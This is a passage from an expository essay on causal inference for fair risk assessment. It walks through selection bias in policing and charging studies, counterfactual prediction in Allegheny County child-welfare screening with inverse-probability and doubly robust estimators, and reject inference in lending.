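Zhao and colleagues prefer to estimate how many times more likely force is for a minority civilian across all encounters. They multiply the ordinary ratio of the two rates by a factor for how overrepresented minorities are in the records. In the first arrest example, the ordinary ratio is 0.675/0.70, or 0.96. Equal numbers of Black and white people were stopped, but Black people outnumber white people 4 to 3 among those arrested. The factor is therefore 4/3, and the corrected ratio is 540/420, or 1.29.

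This method requires the racial mix of encounters, not their total number, but even that mix is hard to find. For New York, the ordinary comparison put the risk of force at 1.29 times as high for Black people as for white people. The corrected ratio was between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on which survey supplied the mix. Those surveys covered residents of the wider metropolitan area or people across the country, so they are poor substitutes for a count of the people New York officers saw. The ratios are therefore better evidence that the selection affects the result than of exactly how large the effect is.

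### The prosecutor as a second decision-maker

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, argue that biased arrests need not invalidate a study of charging. They distinguish the officer's perception of a suspect's race from the prosecutor's later perception of it from the file. The arrest happens between the two. Changing the race stated in the file after the arrest could not affect who had been arrested, so a study of how the prosecutor's perception affects charging can legitimately be limited to arrested people.

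The quantity they estimate is the average effect of perceived race on charging among arrested people:

Σ_x [P(D=1 | Black, x) − P(D=1 | white, x)] P(x)

All of these probabilities are for people who were arrested. This formula takes the difference in charging rates between races at each x and averages it over the cases. The adjusted predictor instead averages the same rates over race at each x.

Both calculations need attribute overlap. The study's other condition is subset ignorability, which means that among arrested people with the same X, the race the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to the decision the prosecutor would make under either perception.

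This condition holds if X includes everything other than race that influenced the prosecutors. In the first arrest example, recording the evidence is enough. The charging rates are then 0.9 and 0.8 when the evidence is strong and 0.3 and 0.2 when it is weak, so the analyst finds the true bias of 10 percentage points in both kinds of case, however biased the arrests were. Recording everything that influenced the prosecutors would also close the backdoor path X ← U → D and justify interpreting the adjusted predictor causally.

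Gaebler and colleagues tested this with simulated arrests in which prosecutors saw a suspect's race, criminal history and police report. They varied the bias of officers and prosecutors across 25 combinations and generated 10,000 datasets for each. When they included the report in the analysis, 94% to 96% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. When they left it out, 1% to 30% did, and the estimates of the prosecutors' bias were too low on average.

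Their measure doesn't capture racial bias in the police report. If an officer exaggerates a report because the suspect is Black, and the prosecutor treats equal reports equally, the effect of race on charging is zero by this definition. The adjusted predictor has the same limitation because it takes the report as given.

### Is the weaker condition plausible?

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) replied to an early draft of the charging paper in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, where they call subset ignorability a "knife-edge" condition. Suppose race affects stops, an unrecorded suspicion affects both stops and force, and race is otherwise as good as random across encounters. The minorities and white people in the records then differ in unmeasured ways, and subset ignorability holds only if their average potential for force happens to match exactly. If the police never stop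 people only for being white, this would require officers to be as violent toward jaywalkers as toward people committing assault. If the groups also differ before the stop, that difference has to cancel the selection bias exactly.

Knox and colleagues also list graphs in which the condition holds without coincidence. In one, race does not affect stops, and in the others, no unrecorded cause affects both the stop and the later decision. They consider these graphs implausible for police violence, because the same officer makes both decisions in the same frame of mind.

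When a prosecutor works only from a file, the officer's suspicion can affect the charge only through what the officer wrote down, so a dataset with the whole file removes the hidden common cause. The condition then holds because the causal graph has no direct arrow from suspicion to the charge, and does not depend on a numerical coincidence. I think this settles most of the dispute. Knox and colleagues are right about force, and Gaebler and colleagues concede in a revised version of their paper that discrimination by a single decision-maker is hard to measure, especially in the use of force. For charging, the remaining question is how much of the file the analyst has.

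### The charging study

Gaebler and colleagues applied their method to felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Their analysis of race covered 25,918 cases, 14,686 with Black suspects and 11,232 with non-Hispanic white suspects. The records listed Hispanic people as white, so the researchers used surnames to separate the two groups. The analysis of gender covered 34,871 cases, of which 5,588 had female suspects.

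The data included criminal history, the alleged offenses, the time and place, and whether the case involved a weapon, a gang, an elderly victim or body-camera footage. The researchers used propensity scores for race and gender to check overlap. Most scores were well away from 0 and 1, so the researchers kept every case.

That check is reasonable for a countywide average, but some offenses were still very rare in one group. The race analysis included 13 kidnapping cases, 12 with Black suspects and one with a white suspect. An adjusted predictor that treated kidnapping separately would estimate the white charging rate from that one case and give that rate 43% of the weight. The study avoided this by fitting a linear model in which race changes the chance of a charge by the same amount for every offense. As with the missing high-scoring women, the estimate then depends on the model's assumption,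 because the data contain little evidence about white kidnapping suspects.

| Comparison | Charged, unadjusted | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 51% and 45% | +2.5 points | +1.4 to +3.7 |
| Black and white suspects | 51% and 50% | −0.8 points | −1.8 to +0.2 |

Prosecutors charged men slightly more often than women in similar cases, and charged Black and white suspects at about the same rate. The model predicted charging fairly well, ranking a charged case above an uncharged one 86% of the time. However, the dataset lacked some of the information prosecutors used, such as forensic evidence. The uncertainty intervals for the sex and race comparisons account for chance but not for this missing information.

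The researchers calculated how strongly a hidden factor would have to predict both race and charging to reverse the sign of each result, and compared that strength with the columns in their data. A factor as informative as criminal history or the presence of a weapon would not be enough, but one as informative as the alleged offenses or the police district could reverse the result for race. In the most extreme comparison, with a factor as informative as every column except the alleged offenses, the effect of race could exceed 13 percentage points.

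Gaebler and colleagues interpret this as evidence that race and gender had limited effects on charging in the county. This seems fair as a best guess, but the quality of the evidence against a suspect could plausibly matter as much to a prosecutor as the alleged offense. The study therefore makes a large bias unlikely but does not rule it out. Research elsewhere is mixed. Gaebler and colleagues cite a study by Rehavi and Starr of nearly 40,000 people in the federal system, which found that prosecutors' use of charges with mandatory minimum sentences was a main source of racial gaps in sentencing. Robertson and colleagues found no racial bias in an experiment that varied the suspect's race in made-up cases.

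Equal charging rates can still leave one group with most of the charges. The county's prosecutors charged 748 of the 1,637 Black and white suspects accused of drug possession, at nearly the same rate for each race. But 62% of those charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents. An adjusted predictor trained on these decisions would reproduce this imbalance because it doesn't change whom the police arrest.

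### Selection and counterfactual fairness

Selection causes a further problem for the corrected predictor, which uses the test score that a woman would have had as a man. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, examine an assumption behind most such models. The models treat the background factors as independent of each other and of S, and allow nothing to cause both S and another variable. Together these imply

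X(s) is independent of S, for every s

where X(s) is the record a person would have had with attribute s. A randomized trial guarantees this by drawing lots. For law school applicants, it would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, their grades and test scores would look like those of the women who applied.

Fawkes and colleagues doubt this, because some of those men might never have gone to college or taken the test if they had been women. They also give the example of a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who still applies despite the disability is probably exceptional, and would have been an exceptional applicant without it. The usual models would match that person with an average applicant who has no disability, so the correction would be too small. Similarly, if obstacles kept all but the strongest women from applying in the admissions example,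 the six-point gap between female and male applicants' average scores understates the women's disadvantage.

Their formal argument starts from the whole population, where they accept that birth sex is close to random. That assumption still holds after selection into a dataset only if being male would multiply every woman's chance of selection by the same factor, whatever her record. They show that this can't be true of the Adult income data. Women in the population are a little under half as likely as men to be in that file, so the factor would have to be about 2.1. But the file includes every woman in the census data who met a few rules, such as working more than zero hours. Each of these women already had a 100% chance of selection, so her chance as a man would have to be about 210%, which is impossible.

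Fawkes and colleagues prove that a predictor built on such a model satisfies statistical parity within the dataset even when the assumption fails. They argue that it then has no further causal meaning, which removes the main reason for choosing counterfactual fairness over a simpler group criterion.

The adjusted predictor does not require S to be as good as random, because the intervention is on X. S and X can even share causes. If family history influences both a suspect's race and criminal record, the path X ← history → S → D runs through S, and adjusting for S blocks it. A path through family history stays open only if that history also affects the charge in some other way, for instance if it determines whether the suspect can afford a lawyer who persuades the prosecutor.

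### Changing race, or the perception of it

Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their formal argument. In the United States, a child's race is associated at birth with the family's education, wealth and neighborhood, so they see no population in which race is close to random. They also ask whether imagining a person with a different race should mean changing these things too.

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object to the idea of changing a person's race while holding everything else fixed. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, a 2023 post by Jessica on a statistics blog, summarizes their case. Kohler-Hausmann argues that such a change reduces race to skin color, when race is a social category tied to how people live and how others treat them. Hu imagines Jamal, a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at a mostly Black high school,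 and asks who his white counterpart would be. It could be Greg with a 3.7 at the same school, with a 3.9 after a correction for the school's racial gap in grades, or with a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby. Whether Jamal's treatment looks fair may depend on which Greg he is compared with, and no dataset can settle which comparison is right.

One reply is to change something more specific than race. Gaebler and colleagues build on 2011 work by Greiner and Rubin, who study the effects of characteristics perceived by a decision-maker. A researcher can change the perception of race, for example by replacing "white" with "Black" in an incident report. Everything that happened before the prosecutor opened the file stays the same, including the effects of race on the suspect's life. Knox and colleagues instead imagine a different person in the same encounter, with the same place, time and behavior.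 Skin color, dialect and clothing can all change together.

The perception approach makes the question answerable and fits the legal idea of disparate treatment, or treating someone differently because of race. But the objection still partly applies, because someone has to decide which details in a file count as signs of race and which as facts about the case, a smaller version of Hu's question. For example, a file may still contain a name and a home address, from which a prosecutor can guess race. If the experiment changes only the stated race, a prosecutor who reacts to the address will appear unbiased.

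The objection is serious for the corrected predictor, because the software has to produce a specific counterpart to Jamal, Greg, and put Greg's record into the model. The adjusted predictor needs no counterpart, because it keeps Jamal's record and averages how decision-makers treated Black and white people with that record. This makes sense if S means race as the decision-makers perceived it.

The office still has to choose which variables go in S and which go in X. If the address is part of X, the predictor keeps whatever effect the address had on past charges, including any effect it had as a sign of race. The office could move the address into S and average over it too. But S would then have a separate value for each combination of race and neighborhood, and the records would need to contain every kind of case for each combination.

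## Child-welfare screening: predicting what happens without an investigation

When someone calls a child-welfare hotline in the United States to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the agency will investigate the family. The agency wants to know which children are at risk if it does not investigate, so it needs to predict an outcome under a particular decision. A model that imitates past screeners would only predict what they would have decided.

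In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues built a forecast for child-welfare screening with data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The decision D is 1 if the county investigates and 0 if it does not. The outcome Y is 1 if the hotline receives another referral about the family within six months. S is race, and X is everything else on file about the call and the people involved. The target is P(Y(0)=1 | s, x), the chance of a new referral if the county does not investigate.

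### Why recorded outcomes understate some risks

Take 2,000 made-up calls, half about families with earlier neglect reports and half about families new to the hotline.

| Family | Investigated | New referral if investigated | New referral if not | New referral overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reports | 90% | 20% | 60% | 24% |
| First report | 20% | 25% | 30% | 29% |

An ordinary risk score fitted to all the recorded outcomes reproduces the rates in the last column, so it ranks families with a first report as higher risk. Without an investigation, however, families with earlier reports are twice as likely as those with a first report to have a new referral. Their recorded rate is lower because the county investigated nearly all of them and the investigations prevented some new referrals. If the county relied on the score and stopped investigating these families, their rate of new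 referrals would rise from 24% to 60%.

The last column is a weighted average of the two before it:

P(Y=1 | x) = P(D=1 | x) P(Y=1 | D=1, x) + P(D=0 | x) P(Y=1 | D=0, x)

The more often the county investigates a kind of family, and the more those investigations help, the further the recorded rate falls below the risk without an investigation.

Adding D as a model input does not fix this by itself. When Coston and colleagues tried it on simulated data, the model still underestimated risk for people who had received treatment. An analyst would also have to set D to 0 for every family when making predictions. With a flexible model, that amounts to training only on uninvestigated calls.

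### Three assumptions behind the forecast

Coston and colleagues fit their model only to calls that the county did not investigate, then apply it to every call. The justification is the general result for potential outcomes, with d set to 0:

P(Y(0)=1 | s, x) = P(Y(0)=1 | D=0, s, x) = P(Y=1 | D=0, s, x)

The first step assumes no unmeasured confounding, meaning that screeners did not act on signs of risk missing from the data. Coston and colleagues consider this reasonable because the data contain most of the information screeners use, including the type of allegation and their own ratings of risk and danger.

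There is evidence against it, though. Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS, 2024) describes a study in which Kawakami and colleagues watched and interviewed its screeners. The screeners built a story of each case from qualitative details of the allegations and used it to decide whether to rely on the county's risk score. If a caller describes something alarming that the allegation codes and ratings don't fully capture, the screener will probably investigate. The uninvestigated calls are then milder than their records suggest, and a model fitted to them will underestimate the risk for the investigated ones.

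The second step assumes consistency, which here requires that investigating one family does not affect another's outcome. Coston and colleagues treat all the children in a family as receiving the same decision, since siblings would affect each other's outcomes.

The last expression also needs decision overlap for the baseline decision, P(D=0 | s, x) > 0, so every kind of call must have some chance of *not* leading to an investigation.

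Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every referral under the Child Protective Service statutes, but staff have discretion over General Protective Service referrals, which include allegations such as neglect and truancy, according to *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) reports that 21% of referrals in 2017 required an investigation. No amount of data would show what happens when the county doesn't investigate these referrals, but screeners don't need that prediction because they have to send them for investigation anyway.

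This model uses race as an input instead of averaging over it. Coston and colleagues give the example of a girl who is likely to fail an exam because earlier teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If a predictor estimated how she would do had she always been male, she might not get a tutor. Averaging over race, as the adjusted predictor does, would understate some children's risk and would also require attribute overlap.

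### Inverse-probability weights and doubly robust estimates

To check a forecast's accuracy, the county must compare it with what would have happened to all 2,000 families without an investigation. It has those outcomes for only 900 families, 800 of which were reported for the first time. Of these 900, 33% were referred again. Without an investigation, the figure for all 2,000 would be 45%, halfway between the 30% rate for first reports and the 60% rate for the others.

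Inverse-probability weighting corrects the mix by counting some calls more than others:

(1/n) Σ_i (1 − D_i) Y_i / (1 − π_i)

- The sum runs over all n calls, investigated or not.
- 1 − D_i is 0 for investigated calls, which removes them from the sum.
- Y_i is the recorded outcome, which equals Y(0) for the calls that remain.
- π_i is the propensity score, the estimated chance that the county would investigate a call with this race and record. Dividing by 1 − π_i makes each remaining call stand in for similar calls that the county investigated.

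The county left one in ten families with earlier reports uninvestigated, so each of those 100 calls gets a weight of 10. The 800 uninvestigated first reports each get a weight of 1.25. The first group had 60 new referrals and the second had 240, so the estimate is (60 × 10 + 240 × 1.25) / 2,000, or 0.45.

The doubly robust estimator adds the forecast itself, written m_i:

(1/n) Σ_i [ m_i + (1 − D_i)(Y_i − m_i) / (1 − π_i) ]

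The first term is the model's prediction for call i. The second is a correction, which is zero for investigated calls. For an uninvestigated call, it is the model's error, Y_i − m_i, multiplied by the same weight as before. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 0.40 for families with earlier reports. That would mean 40 new referrals among the 100 uninvestigated families, but there were 60. Each of the 20 extra referrals has a weight of ten, so the correction adds 200 / 2,000, or 0.10, to the estimate.

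| Mistake | Weighting alone | Average of forecasts | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Forecast of 0.40 instead of 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Chance of no investigation put at 0.20 instead of 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The doubly robust estimate is wrong only when both models are wrong, and its error then depends on the product of their errors. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) prove in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* that this lets the estimate converge quickly even if each model converges slowly. Fast convergence usually requires fitting the two models on one part of the data and averaging over another.

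The expression in square brackets can also replace the unseen Y(0) in measures of accuracy. For example, among families who would have a new referral without an investigation, recall is the share that a tool flags as high risk. To estimate it, the analyst adds up the expression's values for the flagged calls and divides by the sum for all calls. If a tool flags every family with earlier reports, its recall is 600 / 900, or 67%. Using the recorded outcomes would give 45%, and using only uninvestigated calls would give 20%, so both methods would make the tool look much worse than it is.

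### A group that the county almost always investigates

If the county investigates 98% of the calls about a group, each call it doesn't investigate gets a weight of 1 / 0.02, or 50. With 1,000 calls about the group, the county has only 20 families from which to estimate what happens without an investigation. If eight of them have a new referral, the estimated rate is 40%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. One more family with a new referral would raise the estimate by five points, because each family represents 50.

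For a group of the same size that the county investigates half the time, the weight is 2 and the standard error is about 2 points. The county's estimates are therefore least precise for the group it investigates most, where it has the most reason to ask whether it investigates too much.

Large weights also magnify mistakes in the propensity score. If the model estimates the chance of investigation at 99% when it is really 98%, the weight doubles from 50 to 100, and the weighted estimate doubles from 40% to 80%. The same one-point error at 50% would change the weight only from 2 to 2.04. The doubly robust estimator is less sensitive to these mistakes if its forecasts are good, but those forecasts come from the same 20 families or from a model's extrapolation.

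### A fairness correction that harmed the less-treated group

Coston and colleagues first tested their approach on 100,000 simulated cases, where they knew every potential outcome. They created two groups of equal size and equal need. Without treatment, 40% of people would have a bad outcome, and treatment cut each person's risk by 90%. The groups differed only in their treatment rates, which were 40% and 71%.

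The model that forecasts outcomes without treatment performed better than the ordinary model when both were judged by the true outcomes without treatment, but it looked worse when they were judged by recorded outcomes. The doubly robust evaluation came closest to the results based on the true outcomes.

They then applied a standard fairness correction meant to achieve equalized odds, which means the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both groups. Because the scores are probabilities, they measured the false negative rate as the average of 1 minus the score among people with a bad outcome.

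| False negative rate | Less-treated group | More-treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, before correction | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Outcomes without treatment, before correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recorded outcomes, after correction | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Outcomes without treatment, after correction | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The original scores were already fair in the sense that matters for deciding whom to treat. They looked slightly unfair in the records because treatment had prevented many bad outcomes among high-risk people, especially in the more-treated group. More of that group's remaining bad outcomes were therefore among people with low scores, so the model seemed to miss more cases there. The correction removed this apparent gap, but it gave people in the less-treated group who needed help lower scores than equally needy people in the other group, which would make their existing disadvantage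 worse.

Coston and colleagues prove that equal error rates in the records imply equal error rates without treatment only if a balance condition holds. It holds under a set of independence conditions. One of these is that past decisions were unrelated to group among people with the same score and the same outcome without treatment, Y(0). Where past decisions favored one group, the balance condition could be met only if several differences happened to cancel.

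The simulation is an easier test of the estimator than a real agency's records would be. Its rules match the form of the fitted models, so neither model in the doubly robust estimator is wrong. Overlap is also good, since even in the more-treated group only about one person in 400 has a chance of treatment above 98%.

### Results from Allegheny County

The county's data covered over 30,000 calls, with more than 1,000 columns each. Coston and colleagues used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, for the two risk models and the propensity score. In the doubly robust evaluation, the model fitted to uninvestigated calls predicted new referrals more accurately, and its probabilities were about right for both Black and white families. The ordinary model underestimated the risk for both. When judged by the recorded outcomes instead, the model fitted to uninvestigated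 calls seemed to treat the races unequally, because Black families were more likely to have had an investigation that lowered their risk.

The researchers could check such a result against the truth in the simulation, but not here, because nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation. The doubly robust evaluation relies on the same three assumptions as the model, and for an investigated family it uses the model's own prediction in place of the missing outcome. If screeners acted on alarming details that are not in the data, the model and its evaluation will be wrong in the same direction.

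Coston and colleagues therefore looked for outside evidence in social workers' later decisions. After an investigation, the county may offer services to a family or place a child in foster care. The models were not trained to predict placement, but a sensible risk score should be higher for children who end up in foster care.

| | Ordinary model | Model of outcomes without an investigation |
|---|---|---|
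| Share of later placements flagged, if the county flags half of all calls | about half | 73% |
| AUROC for placement | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| AUROC for services | 0.40 | 0.63 |

AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen child who had the outcome above one who did not, so a random ranking scores 0.50. The ordinary model scored slightly below that for placement and clearly below it for services. Flagging half of the calls at random would also have found half of the placements. The model probably did poorly because services and foster care reduce new referrals, which led it to give low risk scores to the families who got them.

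These figures are good evidence against the ordinary model. They are weaker evidence for the other model because they measure agreement with social workers rather than danger to children. If social workers are too quick to remove children from certain families, a model that reproduces this tendency will still score well. An AUROC of 0.62 is also modest, though a model of new referrals is unlikely to predict placement much better.

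### Leaving out near-certain cases

Where decision overlap fails, Coston and colleagues suggest filtering out cases whose decision is nearly certain. They argue that these cases don't need a risk score, since "the decision-maker already knows what to do". Mishler and colleagues followed this advice with the same county's data. They dropped the calls with an estimated chance of investigation above 99%, which made up about 20% of the total and would have had weights over 100.

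The argument for dropping these cases is that nobody needs predictions for them, which is different from trimming records to make an average more precise. Its strength depends on why the decision is certain. It is convincing for referrals that the law requires the county to investigate. Those were 21% of referrals in 2017, so if the researchers' data included them, they could account for most of the calls dropped.

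Habit can also make a screening decision certain. If screeners always investigate families with a parent who was once in foster care, they may not know whether investigating helps. A forecast could change the decision in these cases, but filtering them out leaves the habit in place.

Dropping the near-certain cases matters more if they come mostly from one group. Suppose the hotline receives 1,000 calls about each of two groups. The analyst drops 300 calls about group A and 100 about group B, or 20% of all calls, and audits a risk tool on the rest.

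| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls kept | 700 | 900 |
| Families who would have no new referral without an investigation | 490 | 630 |
| Of these, flagged by the tool | 98 (20%) | 126 (20%) |

The audit finds equal false positive rates, but the county still investigates the 400 families whose calls the analyst dropped. If 40% of those families would have had no new referral without an investigation, then among all families who would have had no new referral, 36% in group A and 25% in group B are flagged or automatically investigated.

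The analyst cannot know the 40%, because the county investigated almost all of these families. Depending on the true figure, the overall rate could be from 20% to 50% in group A and from 20% to 31% in group B. An honest audit would report these ranges and the share of each group that the filter removed.

An imbalance of this kind is plausible in Allegheny County. According to Allegheny County DHS, before the county introduced its risk tool, screeners investigated Black children more often than white children with similar risk scores. The gap was 10.6 percentage points among the highest-risk referrals.

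Mishler and colleagues report that their results did not change substantially when they kept the calls that were almost certain to be investigated. This is only mildly reassuring, because almost all of those calls were in fact investigated. The estimator therefore had to rely on a model's predictions of what would have happened without an investigation, and that model was trained on hardly any similar calls that were not investigated.

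### Equal error rates for outcomes without an investigation

Mishler and colleagues wanted a fairness correction that avoids the harm in the simulation. They aim for counterfactual equalized odds, which replaces the recorded outcome with Y(0). Among families who would have a new referral without an investigation, the tool must flag the same share of each group. It must also flag equal shares of each group among families who would not have a new referral.

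They illustrate this with a school that assigns tutors. Of the students who would fail without a tutor, 60% in the minority group and 40% in the majority group already have one. A tool then satisfies equalized odds on the recorded results by flagging 80% of the students who failed and 10% of those who passed in each group. If tutoring always works and the school follows the tool exactly, the share of students needing a tutor who get one falls to 38% in the minority group and rises to 52% in the majority group. The minority group loses out because more of its students who needed a tutor had one and passed, and the tool flags few students who passed.

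The method randomly changes some of an existing tool's yes-or-no flags. It uses four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original flag, chosen to minimize errors while keeping the gaps between groups below a set limit. It therefore requires each person's group as an input, and two people with the same record can get different results.

Estimating those gaps requires the same three assumptions as before, with a stricter form of decision overlap. For some fixed δ above zero,

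P(D=0 | s, x, flag) ≥ δ

for every combination that occurs. A minimum of 0.02, for example, caps the weights at 50. The original flag is part of the condition because staff may already be acting on it. If an agency investigates everyone its tool flags, the records cannot show what would happen to flagged people without an investigation, and nobody can estimate the tool's false positive rate.

The estimated propensity scores must also stay below 1 by some margin. Mishler and colleagues note that an analyst can guarantee this by capping them, but capping does not add any records. If a family's true chance of avoiding investigation is 2% and the cap reduces the weight from 50 to 20, the correction removes on average only 40% of the forecast's error, so the estimate still depends on the forecast being accurate.

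They applied the method to 5,278 Florida defendants with COMPAS scores, counting release from jail within three days as the baseline decision. The false positive rate was 0.43 for Black defendants and 0.24 for white defendants. With a limit of 0.05 on the gaps between groups, the corrected rates were 0.39 for Black defendants and 0.42 for white defendants. Most of the change came from relabeling 23% of low-risk white defendants as high risk, while 9% of high-risk Black defendants were relabeled as low risk. The overall error rate rose from 0.36 to 0.39. They present this as an illustration because they could not say whether the assumptions held with so few recorded attributes.

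The child-welfare data needed little correction because the gaps in error rates were already small. Weighting false negatives more than twice as heavily as false positives made the method flag every family. Weighting false positives more than one and a half times as heavily as false negatives made it flag almost none. Both rules satisfy the fairness criterion, so equal error rates do not guarantee a useful tool.

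### The county's own tool

Allegheny County has used a risk model in call screening since August 2016. In October 2026, the county DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page still described the model as supporting screeners and their supervisors. This model differs from the one Coston and colleagues built.

The first version combined two forecasts. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, and the other predicted a new referral for children whose first referral the county had not investigated. The second is close to Coston and colleagues' target, but the county dropped it in 2018. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that high scores could reflect custody disputes, in which people call repeatedly about the same issue. Referrals are also the most racially disproportionate stage of the process, so predicting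 them tended to overrepresent Black children. Predicting Y(0) accurately therefore does not ensure that Y is the right outcome to predict.

The second version predicted only court-ordered removal from home. Vaithianathan and colleagues built it from the 45,801 records, out of 82,211, in which the county had investigated. It forecasts what happens with an investigation rather than without one, so every kind of call must have some chance of being investigated. They also compared the scores with hospital records, since removal partly reflects the agency's own choices. A high-risk label was associated with 89% higher odds of a hospital visit for injury among non-Black children, but only 41% higher odds among Black children.

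The score now sets a default decision for some calls. According to Allegheny County DHS, referrals that score at least 18 out of 20 and involve a child under 16 default to an investigation. Those that score 12 or lower default to no investigation if every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do.

Evaluations of the tool are fairly favorable but hard to interpret. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) found in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* that investigations rose by about two percentage points, mostly among high-risk referrals, and that racial gaps generally narrowed. They could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes and COVID-19. Allegheny County DHS cites a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues in which the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk referrals fell from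 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station, reported that the tool has also drawn legal scrutiny. A lawyer for a couple with disabilities told ABA Journal that the US Justice Department had opened an investigation into possible disability discrimination in February 2023. The department declined to comment.

Default decisions affect the records that future models will learn from. If supervisors never overrode the default to investigate, the county would have no new data on what happens to high-risk families without an investigation. In an early study that Allegheny County DHS cites, supervisors overrode about a quarter of these decisions, so each uninvestigated call would get a weight of only about 4. Research elsewhere also suggests that staff use their own judgment. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*,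 found that caseworkers paid attention to very high or low scores but seldom changed their decisions to match.

Overrides preserve decision overlap, but they make the assumption of no unmeasured confounding less plausible. Supervisors have to justify in writing any decision not to investigate a high-risk family. If their reasons are good and appear only in that text, the families they don't investigate are safer than others with the same score, and a model trained on those families will underestimate the risk for high-risk families in general.

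## Lending: repayment is known only for approved applicants

Supervisors in Allegheny County override default decisions often enough to leave some data on high-risk families whom the county did not investigate. A lender that automates its decisions may have no comparable data on low-scoring applicants. If it approves every applicant with a credit score of 600 or more and rejects everyone else, it never learns whether an applicant with a score of 580 would have repaid.

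D is 1 if the lender approves the loan, and Y is 1 if the borrower repays. The target is P(Y(1)=1 | s, x), the chance of repayment if the lender approves. Decision overlap requires P(D=1 | s, x) > 0, but below the cutoff this probability is zero. More applications will not solve this because the cutoff is a fixed rule. Weighting will not solve it either, since the weight would be one divided by zero.

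### Bounds on repayment in two groups

Suppose the lender approves 80% of applicants in group 1 and 10% in group 2, and 90% of approved borrowers in each group repay. Among borrowers, the groups look equally creditworthy. The share of all applicants in group s who would repay is

P(Y(1)=1 | s) = P(D=1 | s) P(Y=1 | D=1, s) + P(D=0 | s) P(Y(1)=1 | D=0, s)

The lender knows every term except the last, the repayment rate that rejected applicants would have had. Without further assumptions, that rate could be anything from 0 to 1.

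| Group | Repaid | Defaulted | Rejected | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 8% | 20% | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| 2 | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.09 to 0.99 |

The width of each group's range equals its rejection rate, so the lender knows least about the group it rejected most often. The repayment rate could be 83 points higher in group 1 or 27 points higher in group 2.

If the lender's score is better than guesswork, it seems reasonable to assume that rejected applicants are no more likely to repay than approved ones in the same group. This assumption lowers the top of both ranges to 0.90, but group 2's range still runs from 0.09 to 0.90. To narrow the range much further, the lender has to estimate how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

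### Reject inference

Lenders call this reject inference. In its simplest form, an analyst fits a model of repayment to approved applicants and uses its predictions to fill in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. The justification is the same as for the child-welfare forecast, with approval as the decision. It assumes consistency, no unmeasured confounding and decision overlap.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains when lending records meet the confounding condition, which it calls "missing at random". The records meet it if the lender bases its decisions only on recorded attributes, for example by always following the same scorecard. They can fail it if staff override the scorecard because of something outside the data, such as a court judgment against the applicant. They can also fail it if an old scorecard used columns the lender no longer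 has, perhaps because of a new privacy rule.

A strict cutoff therefore leaves no unmeasured confounding, since the lender knows exactly why it rejected each applicant, but it violates overlap because no one below the cutoff gets a loan. Giving loan officers discretion can create overlap, but it introduces confounding when they act on impressions that aren't recorded, as with the supervisors' overrides in Allegheny County. If officers approve a few applicants with scores of 580 who seemed unusually reliable in person, those borrowers' outcomes overstate how well the rejected applicants with that score would have repaid.

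Below a cutoff, the imputed outcomes depend on the shape of the model. Suppose repayment is 98% at a score of 700, 95% at 650 and 90% at 600, the cutoff. If repayment keeps falling by five percentage points for every 50 points of score, it will be 70% at a score of 400. If each drop is two percentage points larger than the one before, as in the data so far, it will be 50%. A decision tree would predict about 90%, because it groups everyone below the cutoff with the lowest-scoring approved borrowers.

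Past changes in policy are a better source of overlap. If the cutoff was 550 two years ago, the older loans include outcomes for scores from 550 to 599, and the lender knows why it approved those loans. The lender still has to assume that applicants and the economy have not changed much. Differences in strictness between loan officers could also help, an idea that researchers have developed mainly for judges who set bail.

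Statisticians can sometimes correct for hidden reasons for approval with a shadow variable, a column that predicts repayment but has no influence on approval once we account for repayment and the other attributes. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalyzed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. The problem seems general, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any column that helps, so a column good enough to serve as a shadow variable will probably have influenced the approvals. The method also assumes that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, so it would not help with a strict cutoff.

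### Testing reject inference on random approvals

Most studies of reject inference test it only on borrowers the lender chose to approve, so they cannot show how well it works for rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues had better data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. The data covered 39,579 ordinary approvals, 18,047 rejections and 1,967 applications that Monedo approved at random. They called a loan bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. The share of bad loans was 39% among the ordinary approvals and 66% among the random ones.

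Monedo historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random sample represents the same pool of applicants, between 73% and 84% of the rejected applicants would have had bad loans. The company's scoring was therefore much better than chance, but at least 16% of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

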